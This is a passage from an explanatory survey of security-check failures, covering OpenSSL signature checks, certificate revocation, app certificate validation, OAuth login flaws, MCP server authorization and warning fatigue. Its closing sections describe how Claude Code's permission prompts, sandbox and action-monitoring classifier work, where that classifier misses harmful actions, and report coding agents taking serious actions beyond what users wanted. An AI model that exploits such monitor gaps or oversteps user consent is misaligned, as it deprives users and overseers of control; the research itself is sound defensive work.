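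The curl option was a setting, so developers misunderstood it before the check ran. The flaw CVE-2008-5077 involved the result of a check, so it is closer to the `!= "deny"` comparison in the deletion case.

OpenSSL has a function, `EVP_VerifyFinal`, that checks a digital signature. It returns 1 if the signature is valid, 0 if it is invalid and -1 if an error prevented the check. In the C language, zero counts as false and every other number counts as true, including -1. Code that asked only whether the result was zero therefore accepted an error as a valid signature. OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009) includes the repair, which in simplified form looks like this:

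```c
if (!EVP_VerifyFinal(...))      /* old test: rejects 0 only */
if (EVP_VerifyFinal(...) <= 0)  /* new test: rejects 0 and -1 */
```

A malicious server could get past the check without forging a signature, by sending one so malformed that the function returned -1. The client would then carry on as if the signature were good. The flaw affected clients that used OpenSSL releases before 0.9.8j and connected to servers with DSA or ECDSA keys, two of the common kinds. Connections to servers with RSA keys were not affected.

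The faulty checks were in OpenSSL's own code. The people who maintained the function had documented its three results but still treated them as two in several files. Ordinary tests would have been unlikely to catch this, because the code handles both valid signatures and well-formed but wrong ones correctly, and the mistake shows only when a signature is malformed.

Google's security team found the problem, and oCERT, a group that coordinated security fixes for open-source software, looked for it in other software. The developers of NTP, which sets computers' clocks, Sun GridEngine, which distributes computing jobs, and the software for Belgium's electronic identity cards had misused the same function. Developers had made the same mistake with two related OpenSSL functions in BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, and in Lasso and ZXID. BIND's maintainers rated their case as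 low severity in ISC's *CVE-2009-0025* (2009), so the damage depended on what each program did with the signature.

Lynx, a text-based browser, had nearly the opposite bug. Georgiev and colleagues found that it checked for certificate problems only when a function in GnuTLS, another SSL library, returned a negative number. But for some failures, including self-signed certificates, that function returns 0 and records the problem in a separate status variable. Lynx contained two identical tests for a certificate with no known issuer, and neither could run when the issuer was unknown. A test for "zero or less" would have been right for OpenSSL's function, but callers of the GnuTLS function had to read the status variable whatever the function returned.

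OpenSSL's maintainers corrected the code that called the function but left the function itself unchanged. It still returns 1, 0 or a negative number in OpenSSL 3.6.1, according to the manual page in Debian's *EVP_VerifyInit.pod*. Changing these values would have broken existing programs, but keeping them means that new developers who call the function can still make the 2008 mistake.

### No answer, treated as good news

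Programmers had caused those failures by accident. With revocation, browser makers chose deliberately to let a missing answer count as a favourable one.

To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser can query the certificate authority using a protocol called OCSP or download the authority's list of revoked certificates, called a CRL. If the query fails, a browser that "soft-fails" (fails open, in guardrail terms) proceeds as though the certificate were still good, while one that "hard-fails" (fails closed) refuses to connect.

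Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the choice in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet. Hotel and airport networks often require users to sign in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the certificate authority's, so a hard-failing browser could not open the sign-in page. Whenever an authority's servers went down, the browser would also be unable to open any site that used that authority.

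But soft-fail gave little protection, because an attacker generally has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a revoked certificate, and someone who can do that can usually block the revocation query too. Langley compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The queries were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and they revealed to the certificate authority which sites each user was visiting. Langley announced that Chrome planned to stop making them and would instead receive a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker would then have to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking a single query.

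Critics objected to both halves of the plan. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reported that its staff had used Firefox's optional hard-fail setting since it first appeared without a single problem. This shows that hard-fail can work for some people, but it is weak evidence about hundreds of millions of users on hotel networks. In *State of SSL-brokenness*, a discussion of the pushed list on a mailing list run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, one member asked how smaller browser projects could collect revocations from the whole web, and what Chrome would do with the many revocations that came without a stated reason. The second concern proved justified. In ImperialViolet (2014), Langley acknowledged that authorities mostly hadn't separated important revocations from administrative ones, though he had hoped they would.

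Kirk Hall, one of the two people who had first proposed a pushed list, asked browser makers in 2017 to bring back soft-fail queries as well. In a discussion titled *Certificate lifetimes*, he argued that even if 10% of queries got no answer, warning users in the other 90% of cases would be a great improvement. The reply quoted Langley's comparison of soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

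The two sides were making different assumptions about why queries fail. If a fraction $b$ of attackers can block the query, and 10% of the remaining queries fail by chance, soft-fail stops this share of attacks:

$$0.9\,(1-b)$$

This is Hall's 90% if no attacker can block the query, and 4.5% if 95% of them can. Random failures leave most of the protection intact, but an attacker can cause a failure exactly when the answer would have been "revoked".

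Evidence collected before an attack is harder to block. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* makes this point when discussing Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL bug that could leak servers' private keys. A browser that had already downloaded the list of revoked certificates on a trusted network would still reject a revoked certificate if an attacker later blocked its access to the certificate authority. Firefox moved further in this direction in 2025, when it began checking certificates against a compressed set of revocations stored on the user's computer. Let's Encrypt, a very large certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service the same year.

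### What the developers said

Georgiev and colleagues inferred the causes of certificate-checking mistakes from code. A group at Leibniz University Hannover measured how common these mistakes were, then asked the developers who had made them about the causes.

In 2012 this group examined 13,500 popular free Android apps with Mallodroid, its tool for finding broken certificate checks in app code. It found code that accepted every certificate or every host name in 1,074 of them, or 8%. Because such code might never run, the researchers also attacked 100 apps by hand and succeeded against 41. They did not choose the 100 at random, so 41% is not an estimate for Android apps in general. The vulnerable apps together had between 40 and 185 million users.

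The follow-up, *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013), examined iOS, where Apple reviews every app before release. The researchers installed 1,009 popular apps on an iPhone and attacked their connections. Of the 697 that used SSL, 98 (14%) accepted a false server and leaked sensitive information, so Apple's review had not prevented the problem.

The other 599 apps were safe from this attack, but most handled the failure badly. Only 58 told the user that something was wrong with the certificate. Another 254 showed a misleading message, such as that the password was wrong or that there was no internet connection. The remaining 287 did nothing, froze or crashed. These apps correctly refused the connection but did not tell the user why. A user who is told that the password was wrong will probably type it again, and has no reason to leave the network.

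The researchers contacted 78 developers responsible for 82 vulnerable Android and iOS apps. Thirty-nine replied, and 14 agreed to an interview. Many of the others cited restrictions from their legal departments. Interviews with 14 volunteers can show how the mistakes happened but not how often each cause applies.

Five of the 14 developers had switched off certificate checking during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates, then forgotten to switch it back on. When the researchers explained the danger, three of the five understood it and two did not. One developer had inspected the app's traffic with a network analysis tool, seen that it was encrypted and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test was competent, but it could not show whether the app was connected to the right server, since traffic to an impostor is encrypted too.

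Others used self-signed certificates in the finished product because they were free, and had copied code from a forum that was supposed to make them work. Forum threads about accepting all certificates had more than 30,000 views, while threads about pinning, a stricter technique that ties an app to particular certificates, had fewer than 600.

Telling developers about a flaw wasn't always enough to get it fixed. One team added a host-name check but still accepted every self-signed certificate, which made the check useless because an attacker can write any name into such a certificate. The company behind an online banking app needed two attempts to fix the flaw, even though the researchers had sent it the necessary code.

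The two research groups drew different conclusions from similar failures. Georgiev and colleagues wanted clearer interfaces and more testing with bad certificates. They also advised application developers to set every security option explicitly because defaults can change. For example, curl did not check certificates by default before version 7.10. But Amazon's developers had set the option explicitly, and their setting replaced a safe default with an unsafe value.

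Fahl and colleagues wanted developers to write no SSL code. In their design for Android, an app chooses from a set of secure configuration options, and the operating system does the checking. Developers can accept test certificates on their own devices, but the exception doesn't apply on a customer's phone, so forgetting to remove it does no harm. The operating system also shows certificate warnings itself, so an app can't suppress them. The researchers reported that the design covered the needs of all 13,500 apps from their first study. It would have helped the five developers who had forgotten to restore the checks much more than clearer documentation.

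### Safer defaults and later measurements

Several platforms later made changes that matched these proposals. In 2014, new versions of PHP and Python began checking certificates by default in the standard functions that Georgiev and colleagues had criticised. OpenSSL gained a function for checking host names in 2015. Android 7, released in 2016, let developers declare certificate rules in a configuration file and trust test certificates only in debug builds, much as Fahl and colleagues had suggested. In the same year, Google's app store began blocking new apps and updates that contained a known form of code that accepts any certificate.

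Developers and the libraries they install can still override these defaults. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (Pourali et al., 2024) tested more than 6,000 Android apps by running each one and observing how it validated certificates. Mallodroid could flag code that never runs. This method avoids that problem, but it misses any connection that an app doesn't make during the test. About 5% of the apps from Google's store had insecure certificate checks, compared with more than half of those from a Chinese app store. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8% from 2012, because the methods and samples differ.

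Most of the faults came from third-party libraries rather than the app developers' own code. In some apps, a library had replaced the default certificate check for the whole program, so a developer could write a correct connection, change no defaults and still lose the check because of an advertising or analytics library elsewhere in the app. The missing check in HttpClient, by contrast, had affected only the programs built on it.

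## Why did applications accept OAuth logins they should have rejected?

OAuth, the protocol behind buttons such as "Log in with Facebook", lets a user give an application limited access to their account at another service without revealing the password. Sun and Beznosov (2012) note in *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details* that formal analyses had found OAuth 2.0 secure as long as everyone followed its security guidelines. But as with certificate checking, many applications received correct responses and misinterpreted them.

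### What a token permits

Suppose Alice wants PrintShop, a photo-printing application, to fetch pictures from her account at a photo service. PrintShop sends her browser to the service, where she logs in and sees the permissions that PrintShop wants. If she agrees, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that PrintShop attaches to its later requests. Behind the string is a record like this:

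```
issued to:   PrintShop        (the application Alice approved)
audience:    photo service    (the server that should accept the token)
user:        Alice
scope:       read_photos
expires:     in one hour
```

The scope prevents PrintShop from deleting anything, and the short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the token.

PrintShop can get its token in two main ways. In the authorization code flow, Alice's browser gives PrintShop only a short-lived code. PrintShop's server then contacts the service directly, proves its identity with a secret and exchanges the code for the token. In the implicit flow, the service sends the token itself through Alice's browser or phone, and PrintShop never has to prove its identity. OAuth's designers meant the implicit flow for programs that run entirely in a browser and can't keep a secret.

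### A valid token and a logged-in user

Companies soon began using OAuth for login too, although its designers had intended it for authorization (establishing what an application may do) rather than authentication (establishing who someone is). To log a user in, an application obtains a token, uses it to request the user's profile, and treats whoever supplied the token as the person in the profile.

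The two uses need checks in different places, as Chen, Pei and colleagues (2014) explain in *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*. When PrintShop fetches photos, the photo service must make sure that they go to the application Alice approved. When Alice logs in to PrintShop, PrintShop must make sure that nobody using the device could have altered the user ID, and that the service issued the token to PrintShop. This code skips the second check:

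```python
profile = service.get_profile(token)   # works with any valid token
if profile:
    log_in(profile.user_id)
```

A dishonest application can take advantage of this:

1. Alice tries a quiz app and lets it see her basic profile. The service issues a token to the quiz app, as it should.
2. The quiz app's operator presents that token to PrintShop's server.
3. PrintShop's server uses the token to request a profile. The token is valid, so the service returns Alice's profile.
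4. PrintShop logs the operator in as Alice.

The service's answer in step 3 is correct. PrintShop has flattened the token to "valid", ignoring which application it belongs to and what Alice agreed to. She let a quiz app see her name, and its operator now controls her PrintShop account. The missing check belongs between steps 3 and 4:

```python
info = service.inspect(token)
if info.valid and info.issued_to == PRINTSHOP_ID:
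    log_in(info.user_id)
```

OAuth 2.0 made this mistake easier to make. In OAuth 1.0, an application signed each request with its own secret, so no other application could use its tokens. OAuth 2.0 replaced the signatures with bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The developers of Friendcaster, an Android app with this flaw, told Chen and colleagues they thought Facebook still tied each token to one application and checked this on every request.

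### Developers who followed the instructions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Explicating SDKs*, found the same flaw while studying Microsoft's Live Connect, a software development kit (SDK) for adding logins to applications. Its guide described how an application running only on the user's device should get a token and request the user's profile. The guide did not warn that these steps become unsafe if the application also sends the token to its own server to log the user in. A developer who followed every instruction and then added this server login could end up with the same problem as PrintShop.

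The researchers spent 12 person-months looking for such unstated assumptions in three SDKs. They built a formal model of each SDK and the systems around it, with a placeholder for any application that obeyed the documentation. A verification tool then searched for sequences of events that would give an attacker access. Each such sequence meant either that the model was wrong or that the SDK relied on something its documentation didn't mention. The researchers corrected the model or added the assumption, and ran the search again.

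They then tested real applications. Of 27 Windows 8 apps that had a server and used another company's login, 21 (78%) accepted a token issued to a different app. Tests of two other assumptions succeeded against six of seven websites in one case and 14 of 21 in the other. The percentages are rough because the samples are small and the researchers found them through searches.

Another assumption concerned Facebook's SDK for PHP. Its instructions had separate pieces of example code for identifying the user, requesting data and creating a logout link. A page that used the logout code without the data request code could leak a credential from which an attacker could work out the application's secret. Nothing in the instructions indicated that the two pieces belonged together. Facebook changed the SDK so that the logout code was safe by itself.

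Microsoft fixed a different problem by rewording a comment. A Live Connect example contained an empty function with a comment telling the developer to save a token under "the user id on the site". Microsoft meant the ID from the website's own account system, but the researchers showed that a developer who used the Microsoft ID instead could create a security hole. The new comment is clearer, but unlike Facebook's repair, it works only if the developer reads it.

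### How common the mistakes were

Sun and Beznosov examined three login providers and 96 popular English-language websites that accepted Facebook logins. They recorded the traffic passing through the browser, worked out attacks by hand on 15 sites, and then used partly automated tools to test all 96.

On 64% of the sites, an attacker could log in as someone else by submitting a stolen or guessed credential, which could be a token, a code or a user profile. This category is broader than the PrintShop attack. On 9% of the sites, a profile was enough, so the attacker needed only the victim's public Facebook identifier. Twelve sites received profiles through Gigya, a company that handled logins from several providers and signed the results. Half of those sites never checked the signature, much like a program that computes a policy verdict and never reads it.

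During the study, Facebook changed its SDK to stop storing access tokens in cookies, where eavesdroppers could read them. The change broke login on sites that relied on those cookies. When Sun and Beznosov repeated their tests, they found that developers at many sites had got login working again by saving the token in a cookie themselves or sending it in a web address.

Chen and colleagues looked at 616 popular mobile apps, almost all for Android. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 (60%) used it insecurely. Among 72 apps with Facebook login, 61 used the ordinary implicit flow and were open to the same attack as PrintShop.

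Facebook already offered a remedy. An application's server could add to each request a value computed from the token and the application's secret, and Facebook would check that the token belonged to that application. Eleven of the 72 apps used this option, and ten did so correctly. Keek, a video app, instead ran the check on the user's phone and had the phone report success to Keek's server. An attacker controls their own phone, so they could report success even if the check failed.

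### Consent to part of a request

Applications can also misread a token's scope. PrintShop might request access to Alice's photos and her contacts, and Alice might agree only to the photos. The OAuth 2.0 specification lets the service issue a token with a narrower scope than the application requested, but the service must then report the scope it granted. An application loses this information if it records only that Alice connected her account:

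```python
if response.access_token:
    account.connected = True
```

When PrintShop later tries to read the contacts, the service should refuse, so Alice's data stays private. But PrintShop might then handle the refusal badly, by showing an empty list as if Alice had no contacts, or by sending her back to the consent page until she agrees to everything. A better application would compare the granted scope with the requested one and turn off only the features that need the missing permission. The three studies tested who could log in, so they don't show how often applications mishandle missing permissions.

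### Careless developers or a loose specification?

Developer error explains some of these failures. Half of Gigya's customers in the study ignored the signatures it supplied, and Keek's developers trusted a message from a device that an attacker could control. But carelessness is a weak explanation for a mistake that 61 of 72 applications share. Wang and colleagues argue that the developers were reasonably careful, because they used the token to query the provider just as the documentation described. They think it is unrealistic to expect most developers to work out what each protocol message proves.

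The specifications gave developers little help because neither version of OAuth covered user login, although both used the word "authentication" for the step in which an application proves its own identity. OAuth 2.0 also calls the application the "client" and its password the "client secret". Chen and colleagues blame such terms for mistakes like those of Pinterest and Quora, which included their secrets in their phone apps, where anyone who took an app apart could extract them.

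Wang and colleagues reported the token problem to OAuth's working group in June 2012, and the group added a section about it to the specification. Chen and colleagues published a study two years later in which most of the Facebook logins still had the flaw. Some of those apps may have been older than the warning. Of the 11 apps that used Facebook's extra check, ten used it successfully. This suggests that developers could manage the check once they knew they needed it, although those 11 apps may simply have had more careful developers.

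Sun and Beznosov blame design decisions that traded security for simplicity, but acknowledge that this simplicity helped OAuth spread quickly. Many developers had struggled with the signatures that version 2.0 removed, so a stricter protocol might have had fewer users or produced different mistakes. Still, the loose specification explains more of the evidence than carelessness does, because the simplest way to build a login was insecure and the check that would have fixed it was optional.

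### Fewer choices

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) removed or narrowed several of these choices. In such documents, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reasons.

| Design choice | Rule in RFC 9700 |
|---|---|
| Sending tokens through the browser (implicit flow) | Applications should not do this unless they have prevented token leaks and injected tokens |
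| Collecting the user's password and exchanging it for a token | Applications must not do this |
| Matching the return address against the registered one | The match must be exact, except for port numbers in some local addresses |
| Tying a code to the login that requested it (PKCE) | Applications that can't keep a secret must do this, and all authorization servers must support it |
| Limiting which servers accept a token | Tokens should have a restricted audience, and servers must refuse tokens meant for others |

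PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents someone who intercepts an authorization code from using it. The application creates a random value at the start of a login and sends only a hash of it. To exchange the code for a token, the application must send the original value, which a thief who has only the code doesn't know.

Moving to the authorization code flow would also stop the attack on PrintShop. PrintShop's server would accept only a code and redeem it under its own identity, and the service would reject a code it had issued to the quiz app. The service would then make the comparison that PrintShop's developers forgot. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, adds a signed ID token whose audience is the application, but the application still has to check the audience field.

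The new rules don't repair existing software, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that following them may stop some systems from working together. Less than a year after the rules came out, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) drafted *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* to address new attacks.

### AI agents and their tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP client inside the AI application calls tools that an MCP server offers, such as a search of a company's files. In MCP's July 2026 specification, the client has PrintShop's role, the MCP server accepts tokens like the photo service, and an authorization server issues them.

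The Model Context Protocol's rules for these connections changed quickly. Its first version did not require authentication, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A revision in March 2025 introduced OAuth for connections over the web, and another in June required servers to check that each token was issued for them. But the June specification also made authorization itself optional, so a server could comply without using OAuth.

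The Model Context Protocol's 2026 rules forbid "token passthrough", in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. Suppose an MCP server gives agents access to a code-hosting site. If the server forwards whatever token it receives and the site accepts it, this shows that the token is valid, but not that it was issued for the MCP server. PrintShop made much the same mistake. *ADR-005*, a design record for one MCP server, describes replacing two token checkers that broke the rules with one that verifies a token's audience, the service it was issued for.

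Developers will probably notice an overly strict audience check sooner than a missing one, as with other errors that wrongly block actions. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) cites a project in which a mismatched field made token validation fail, which blocked requests.

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% exposed their tools without any authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. The two studies don't show that OAuth use declined, because their samples differ and servers that require a login are harder to test.

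Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar application register itself automatically. These servers let anyone register any return address, so an attacker could have a victim's login code sent to their own site. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show the return address, so users were unlikely to notice. PKCE, which ties a login code to the application that requested it, was missing or weakened on 81 servers. Many servers had more than one of these flaws. The study included only servers that offered automatic registration and that outsiders could test, so the results may not apply to private company servers.

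Many MCP servers, including 81 of the 119, also act as applications towards another service, and a user's consent can then be attached to the wrong party. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a server that uses one identity with an outside service for all its clients. After a user approves one client, the outside service may store that approval and skip the consent page for the next client, even if that client is malicious. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mistake, in which a server stores the result of one authorization and reuses it regardless of who is calling. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that this mistake is common.

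The July 2026 revision tightened the rules again. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, clients must now check which authorization server sent a response if the response includes that information, and must not reuse credentials with a different authorization server. The revision also discourages dynamic registration in favour of a method that ties a client's identity to a document at a web address. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that many developers still omit the audience check. That is a vendor's impression, and Zhou and colleagues didn't include the check among the nine types of flaw they tested for, so it is unclear how many MCP servers accept tokens meant for another service.

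## Why do developers and users pass over warnings?

A warning is a third verdict between allow and block. Software shows one when it detects a reason to stop an action but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking it, and a person then decides. The policy check does this when it returns "ask" for the deletion. If the person always says yes, the warning only delays the action. Researchers have measured how often people proceed past browser warnings, and Anthropic has published similar figures for its coding agent.

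### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

When a certificate check fails, a browser usually lets the user continue. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues gave 100 people simple tasks, such as looking something up on their bank's website, and made a certificate warning appear on the way. With Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, 90% of people clicked through to the bank. With Firefox 3, which had a redesigned warning, 55% did. The rates were 5 to 10 percentage points higher on a library's website, where less was at stake. But in the researchers' online survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue past such a warning.

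People in a laboratory may click through warnings because they have nothing to lose. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of 57 participants clicked through a warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

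### Warnings in ordinary use

Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* by counting real decisions. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings shown in mid-2013 to people who had agreed to share browser statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
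| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed five of these six warnings most of the time, which contradicts the common view that nobody heeds them. The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain because it comes from about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome's.

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, because both browsers took them from the same Google list of dangerous sites, which had very few false alarms. Certificate errors often have innocent causes. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* lists several, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and Wi-Fi sign-in pages. Somebody who clicks through a certificate warning may be making the right decision, so a high click-through rate doesn't prove carelessness. It does suggest that the warning would stop few people during a real attack.

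### How much of the difference was design?

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and harmless errors alone don't explain the difference. The effort required doesn't seem to explain it either. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one. But Chrome users also clicked through malware warnings more often, even though Chrome required two clicks for those and Firefox one. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last confirmation went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change it.

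A warning's appearance had more effect on whether users clicked through it. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested six alternative warnings on Chrome users. A copy of Firefox's warning, which had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, lowered Chrome's click-through rate from 68% to 56%. The original had a rate of 33% in Firefox, so copying the design closed about a third of the gap.

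Some of the rest of the 37-point gap came from differences in when the browsers let users choose. Chrome blocked certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, if their certificates failed, with no option to continue. Users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt counted only the warnings that users could bypass, so Chrome's figure left out many sites where people would probably have been most careful. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

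Firefox also saved a user's exception for a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits another such site nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome shows ten warnings and records nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%, although the person made the same choices in both browsers.

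### Habituation

Chrome users may also have stopped reading warnings because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. The most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through about half of these within 1.7 seconds and 82% overall. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through half of these within 2.7 seconds and 57% overall.

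This pattern fits habituation but doesn't prove it. People may expect an unknown issuer on a site that has never had a proper certificate but be surprised by an expired certificate on a familiar site. Akhawe and Felt doubt that unknown issuers simply occur on less important sites, because Firefox users confirmed exceptions at similar rates for every type of error. But those users had already clicked twice to get past the warning, so they were a poor group for studying hesitation.

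### Warnings for developers

Developers see warnings too, in their editors, in their consoles and in reports from static-analysis tools, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tested whether a library could use its own messages to steer developers away from insecure encryption. They modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, so that it responded to certain insecure choices with a message like this:

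```
WARNING      This encryption algorithm is weak
Where        File, line number and the line of code
Risk         Others may be able to read the data
Fix          Secure code to use instead
Turn off     How to silence this particular warning
```

The researchers invited Python developers by email and through forums, without mentioning security, and randomly assigned them the ordinary library or the modified one. Each of the 53 developers whose results counted had two tasks: to encrypt some text, and to generate a key and store it safely. The message appeared only after the code ran successfully, when a developer would normally move on to the next task.

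Developers who were shown the message produced a secure solution in 8 of 11 cases. With the ordinary library, only 1 of 22 solutions that started with comparable mistakes ended up secure. Everyone who was shown the message noticed it, and most of those who changed their code wrote their own version of the fix instead of pasting the example. The message did not stop their programs from working or make them rate the library as harder to use.

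The effect is large, but it comes from only 11 cases, and the participants were unpaid volunteers who were probably more interested than most developers. The 8 in 11 figure also excludes five others who left the study after seeing a warning. The warnings covered only half of the insecure solutions in the group with the modified library. Each developer saw at most a few warnings, so the experiment can't show whether people would still read them after seeing dozens.

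Gorski and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and colleagues in which developers gave false alarms and complicated messages as reasons for not using static-analysis tools. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Barik and colleagues, which found compiler errors about as hard to read as source code. PyCrypto's messages had an advantage on false alarms, because a weak algorithm is weak even when a developer chooses it on purpose. *Listen to Developers*, a 2020 follow-up, criticised earlier designs and was the first in this line of work to start from developers' own views instead of research on ordinary computer users.

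A correct warning can still become a nuisance. The Python library urllib3 prints one whenever a program makes an encrypted connection without checking the certificate. A developer whose test server has a self-signed certificate sees it on every request, and many silence it:

```python
urllib3.disable_warnings()
response = requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The first line hides the warning about unchecked certificates, and the second turns off the certificate check. The developer meant to dismiss one warning about a test server, but the first line applies to the whole program. If another part later connects to a payment server without checking its certificate, urllib3 won't report that either.

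### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can ask for permission far more often than a browser shows warnings. Claude Code originally let its agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

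These rates are hard to interpret alone, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do read some requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure is weak evidence that they would spot a dangerous command.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than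 the classifier alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even early on, about 83% of testers approved the command, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure.

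Anthropic sells the classifier and published the results, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. In the browser studies, people were more careful when their own bank passwords were at risk, so developers protecting their own files might do better than 13.6%. They would have to do far better to match the classifier.

In the earlier worked example, review was better than blocking only if the reviewer missed less than about a third of the harmful requests. These testers missed 86.4%. For a request with a 10% probability of harm, review then has an expected loss of 9.64, more than twice the loss from blocking. After 50 prompts, the testers missed about 95%, which raises the expected loss to 10.5, more than the loss from allowing the request without review.

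### From "ask" to "always allow"

People who get tired of prompts can also stop them from appearing. Suppose an agent in Claude Code tries to run a project's tests with Python, and the user chooses to allow all Python commands from then on. If the agent later writes a Python script that deletes a directory, the new rule lets the script run without a prompt. The user would have seen a prompt if the agent had tried to delete the directory with an ordinary shell command.

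By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python, which Anthropic notes is nearly the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If a policy's author used "ask" for everything risky and seldom used "deny", these settings reduce its three verdicts to "allow".

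Firefox's remembered exceptions were much narrower than a rule for all Python commands, which covers programs that the agent hasn't written yet. Each exception covered one certificate on one site, so an attacker who presented a different certificate would trigger a new warning.

Other coding agents offer similar shortcuts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, which has manual, semi-automatic and automatic approval and can save permissions for later sessions. Users who approve automatically do not necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can stop an agent that drifts off course over several minutes, but it is little help against a single command that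 immediately deletes a directory.

### Asking less often

One way to reduce prompts is to limit what a command can damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Inside it, commands can change files only in the project's directory and connect only to approved servers. The user sees a prompt only when a command tries to go beyond these limits. Anthropic later reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox doesn't protect the project's own files, so in the deletion case the agent could still remove a directory inside the project without asking.

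Claude Code's "auto mode" instead gives most of the decisions to the classifier from the experiment. A quick check that leans towards blocking screens each action that existing rules haven't settled. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about it and makes the final decision. Neither check receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. Auto mode also ignores rules as broad as the one for all Python commands.

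In Anthropic's tests, the two checks together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, down from 8.5% for the quick check alone. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

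Data from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is less decisive because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

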